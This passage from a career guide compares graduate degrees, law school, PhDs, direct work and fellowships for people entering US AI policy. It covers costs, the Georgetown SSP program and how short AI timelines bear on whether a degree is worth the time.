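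A student who would have to stop working should usually choose a funded place at Princeton or Yale over paying full price for SSP. For someone with a relevant Washington job and a large SSP scholarship, the costs are close enough that two more years of policy experience would probably make SSP the better choice.

Few applicants will get to make this choice, because the funded programs are small. Princeton's main program takes about 70 students a year and Yale's about 35. But Anschell estimates that Harvard's MPP, which offers much less aid, gets three times as many applications as Princeton's program and seven times as many as Yale's. The estimate assumes that the three schools admit similar shares of applicants. If the estimate is roughly right, many people who pay for Harvard never applied for a free place elsewhere.

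Applying takes little time or money. Anschell spent about 40 hours applying to four schools, not counting study for the GRE admissions test, and neither Princeton nor Yale charged an application fee. A funded offer can help even an applicant who turns it down. A friend of Anschell's used Howard University's offer of full tuition and $35,000 a year to get the same amount from another school.

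## When is law school, a PhD or going straight to work the better choice?

For someone who wants to work in policy, a policy master's is usually the shortest and cheapest graduate degree. Law school is better for people who want jobs that only lawyers can do, and a PhD for people who want to be researchers. Anyone who can already get a relevant job or fellowship should usually take it before considering any of these degrees, especially if advanced AI may be only a few years away.

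The table compares the four routes for someone starting in fall 2027. The law school figure assumes $70,000 a year, which 80,000 Hours' *Should you go to law school in the US* gives as roughly what many highly ranked private schools charged in 2021. The current price is probably higher.

| Route | Length | Finish | Tuition | What it qualifies someone for | If policy doesn't suit them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
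| Policy master's (SSP) | 2 years | 2029 | $99,288 | Federal jobs at GS-9, many think-tank jobs | Some value to companies and nonprofits |
| Law degree | 3 years | 2030 | Up to about $210,000 | Legal jobs, plus most jobs open to people with a master's | Practicing law |
| US PhD | 5–6 years | 2032–33 | Usually none | Professorships, senior research and science funding jobs | Academic or technical research |
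| Direct entry | None | – | None | Junior jobs in Congress and think tanks, federal jobs at GS-5 | Little time or money lost |

### Law school

An expensive law degree (the Juris Doctor, or JD) would cost someone who gives up a $65,000 job about $405,000, including three years of lost pay, compared with about $229,000 for SSP without a job or aid. Many people would pay less, since some state universities charged state residents under $20,000 a year in 2021 and several top schools offer large merit scholarships. For now, law students can also borrow more than twice as much in federal loans each year as policy students.

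Most top law schools also help graduates in lower-paid public interest jobs repay their loans. 80,000 Hours says people who go straight into policy would probably earn little enough to qualify. The more generous schemes left graduates with around $40,000 a year after taxes and loan payments, and often forgave the remaining debt after ten years. Terms vary by school and these figures predate the 2026 loan changes, so applicants should check each school's current terms.

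A law degree and a master's both qualify someone for GS-9 on the federal pay scale, so the main reason to spend a third year studying is to get a job that requires a lawyer. Litigators, general counsels and attorney-advisors at federal agencies need law degrees, and law professors generally do too. Lawyers at AI companies such as Google DeepMind advise on legal compliance, and senior ones often take part in strategic decisions.

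Legal training is also useful in policy jobs that don't require it. A course in administrative law covers how much power an agency has to regulate something new, and when a court might stop it. Constitutional law covers which rules a state can make without Congress. Someone drafting an AI bill needs to know both. But most congressional staff don't have a law degree. In a 2017 survey of staff in Washington, about 16% had one and about 30% had a master's.

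Law school offers a strong fallback career, but that fallback is also a risk for someone committed to AI policy. Ten months after graduation, 76% of people who finished accredited law schools in 2021 had jobs that required passing the bar exam. The share was 87% at Harvard and 96% at Columbia. Most of them had presumably wanted to be lawyers, but 80,000 Hours reports anecdotally that many people who enter law school planning to work in policy also end up practicing law. Student debt and three years among classmates competing for corporate jobs push them towards corporate firms.

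The first year of law school is hard to combine with policy work because students often spend 50 to 60 hours a week on their courses. Many cut this to 30 or 40 hours later. Most policy employers care less about law school grades than legal employers do, so students aiming for policy can study less and spend the time on internships. Georgetown and George Washington also have well-regarded part-time law programs, which typically take four years. Someone with a good Washington job could keep it and study law in the evening, as they could at SSP.

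80,000 Hours calls its advice on law school "best guesses", based on public sources and the experiences of people who attended or considered it. It recommends going only with a clear plan for using the degree, and warns against paying full price outside the top 14 schools, where tuition is often similar but career prospects can be much worse. A school's rank matters less for policy jobs where the person hiring isn't a lawyer. Prospective students can easily test their interest by sitting in on a class or reading an appeals court opinion.

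### Taking both degrees

Georgetown offers a joint JD and MA in Security Studies that takes four years, one less than earning the two degrees separately. It still takes two years longer than the MA alone and one year longer than the JD alone, so it saves time only for someone who would otherwise earn both. 80,000 Hours advises most people against joint degrees because one graduate degree is enough to get a policy job. The exception is someone who wants to specialize in an area that combines the two fields, such as national security law.

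WTOP's *Law vs Public Policy* (2023) reports that Joel Fleishman, who led what is now Duke University's policy school, thinks it wise to earn both a law degree and a policy degree. Fleishman had no graduate degree in public policy, so his own career is weak evidence that people need both. Another person quoted in the article makes the more plausible claim that people in policy should study law "in some way". SSP students can take up to four of their twelve courses outside the program, so they may be able to fit in a course on administrative or national security law without spending two more years at university.

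### PhDs and technical degrees

Most American PhD programs charge no tuition and pay students a stipend, but they take five or six years. Someone who left a $65,000 job for a stipend of, say, $35,000 would lose $150,000 to $180,000 in income over that time, about what SSP costs a student who works half-time and has no scholarship.

80,000 Hours thinks a PhD can make sense for people who want to keep the option of an academic career, who can't study without funding, or who can research a relevant policy question for their dissertation. It also suits people who want jobs that require one, such as senior posts in science policy and research funding. Most program managers at DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies for defense and intelligence, have PhDs in science or engineering. Some think tanks require a PhD for senior fellows and program directors, though many accept a master's and policy experience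 instead.

Anyone who wants an American PhD is usually better off skipping the master's. The first one or two years of the PhD are mainly classes, and students who complete them typically earn a master's. Students who already have one can rarely skip this stage. Someone who did SSP first would therefore spend two extra years and up to $99,288 on a master's when the PhD would typically have included one. In Britain and the rest of Europe, students normally take a master's first, then a PhD of three or four years.

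A student who starts a PhD in good faith and loses interest after two years can often leave with a free master's. 80,000 Hours advises against applying with the intention of leaving early, partly because it means misleading the university. PhD classes also tend to teach research methods, which are of limited use for writing policy memos.

Technical degrees are useful in AI policy for people who already have them or want them for other reasons. They add credibility and make it easier to judge technical claims, but 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend starting one just to get into policy. A technical master's usually takes as long as SSP, with a heavier workload and less time for internships. A computer science graduate who wants to move into policy probably needs policy experience more than a second technical degree.

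### Working first

80,000 Hours advises undergraduates to work for one to three years before graduate school, partly because a job in a congressional office or a think tank shows them whether they like policy before they spend $100,000 on a degree. The job also makes them stronger applicants, which improves their chances of a scholarship, and helps them see how their classes relate to real work. A later employer may also pay for some of the degree.

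The main difficulty with going straight to work is getting a job. 80,000 Hours says people commonly apply for several dozen policy positions before they get one. It suggests considering graduate school after a few dozen applications with no interviews or other progress. That test is sensible, but it dates from about 2023. Federal hiring is now well below its usual level and former officials are looking for work, so repeated rejections are weaker evidence that an applicant needs a degree. The same applicant could also struggle to find work after graduating.

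Career changers are one exception to the advice to work before starting a master's. People who are confident about policy and have an offer from their first-choice school also gain less from waiting. Georgetown and some other universities let their own undergraduates earn a bachelor's and a master's in five years. This saves a year, but it leaves less time for internships and for meeting people who aren't undergraduates.

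Applying to graduate school doesn't commit anyone to going. 80,000 Hours suggests applying to a few top programs early, since some allow students to defer and a rejection doesn't seem to hurt later applications. Someone could apply for fall 2027 while looking for jobs, then compare offers in the spring. The danger is that they accept a place because it is the easiest option.

### Can a fellowship replace the degree?

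Policy fellowships are paid, fixed-term placements, often with training. 80,000 Hours argues that fellowships, internships and junior jobs complement a master's more than they replace it. Its example is a student who uses an internship to get into a good master's program, then uses both to win a Presidential Management Fellowship, a program that has since ended.

The Horizon Fellowship is a better test of the claim today. It places people with knowledge of AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in federal agencies, Congress and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes three levels for the 2027 group:

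- Junior fellows typically have less than three years of full-time work experience and no PhD. They earn $78,000 a year and spend six months at a think tank.
- Fellows typically have at least three years of relevant experience or a PhD. They earn $130,000 for a year in an agency, Congress or a think tank.
- Senior fellows typically have at least twelve years of experience, including leadership. They earn $190,000 or more for a year.

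All of them also receive $17,000 towards benefits, and Horizon may renew a placement for a second term. Applicants don't need policy experience, but they must know their technology well, whether from work, classes or serious private study. According to Rutgers, which advertised the fellowship to its students, they must also have the right to work in the United States and be able to start full-time by August 2027. Applications closed on August 30, 2026.

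Horizon says it values ability and knowledge more than formal credentials, and its three levels don't mention a master's. Three years of relevant work can move someone from the $78,000 level to the $130,000 level, while two years of full-time study apparently would not. Over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, though the fellowship can't be the only reason, because Horizon chooses people who were already likely to do well.

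The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that runs another AI policy fellowship, published short biographies of its fellows in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. Of the 18 fellows below senior level, three had or were taking a policy master's, two a law degree, four a PhD and four another kind of master's. Three were still undergraduates, and the biographies of the other two don't make their highest degree clear. The three policy students were at Yale or Harvard, and none of the 18 biographies mentions SSP or SAIS.

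Most of these fellows had some graduate education, but few had the degree that advisers recommend most. Eighteen people at one organization are a small sample, and several of them live outside the United States, where a Washington degree would be less relevant. The biographies also can't show whether applicants with policy degrees had an advantage.

A fellowship such as Horizon's looks like a good, much cheaper substitute for a master's when the goal is a first policy job. It provides training, contacts and a year or so of policy work, which are most of what a student hopes to get from SSP besides the credential. Some employers require a graduate degree, so a former fellow may still need one later. By then they would know which jobs they wanted and could perhaps study in the evening.

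The bigger problem is that few people can get a fellowship. Horizon had placed a little over 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing 35 more in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. By comparison, SSP alone takes about 200 new students a year. Fellows also need the right to work in the United States, which rules out many foreigners.

Shorter programs are easier to combine with a degree. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, is running a full-time fellowship in Washington from January 18 to April 9, 2027, with a $21,000 stipend (GovAI, *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*). Someone could finish it before starting a master's that fall. Horizon's online Career Accelerator, which runs from September to May, lets graduate students work on policy projects alongside their research (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI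 policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*, 2026).

### Is there time for a degree?

Some people in AI policy worry that a degree would take too much of the time left to prepare for advanced AI. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, November 2026). A student who starts a two-year master's program in fall 2027 would graduate in spring 2029, about six months before that period ends. A law student who starts at the same time would still be in school when it ends.

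Others expect AI to change society more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. If so, there will still be plenty of work in 2029 for someone who understands both AI and government. But they also want institutional reform, so their view is hardly a reason to delay useful work.

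80,000 Hours accepts that urgency counts against any graduate degree, especially a six-year PhD on an unrelated subject. But its guide from about 2023 says urgency is rarely a decisive reason for someone who wants to work in AI policy to skip a policy master's. 80,000 Hours was more cautious in November 2025, when it favored shorter or part-time programs for people who expect the key decisions soon.

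The 2023 reply is weaker now, because anyone who takes Christiano's warning seriously has to treat two years as a large part of the time available. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the most important decisions will be over by the time they graduate should discount the degree's benefits to their later work by about a third, while its cost stays the same. Much of the degree's value comes from promotions years later, so short timelines reduce its value more than they reduce the value of a job that starts next month.

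How much this matters depends on what the person would do instead. A recent graduate who can't find a policy job would give up little AI policy work by going to SSP, and might do some through an internship, so the old reply still seems right for them. A congressional aide already working on AI bills would give up two years of that work to study full-time, and should probably keep the job. Short timelines also make Congress more attractive to people without graduate degrees, since credentials matter less there than at agencies. Experienced professionals can try Horizon's separate AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people in the executive branch as quickly as it can.

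Working while studying removes much of the objection, provided the job is in AI policy. The aide could take SSP's evening classes and keep working on the bills, but would have to pay tuition and give up a lot of free time. A part-time student might not finish until 2030, but the delay matters less to someone doing useful work throughout. Part-time students can also leave early without paying for the whole degree. Georgetown charges by the credit, so a student who left after the first year would have paid for four courses, or about $33,000 at current rates.
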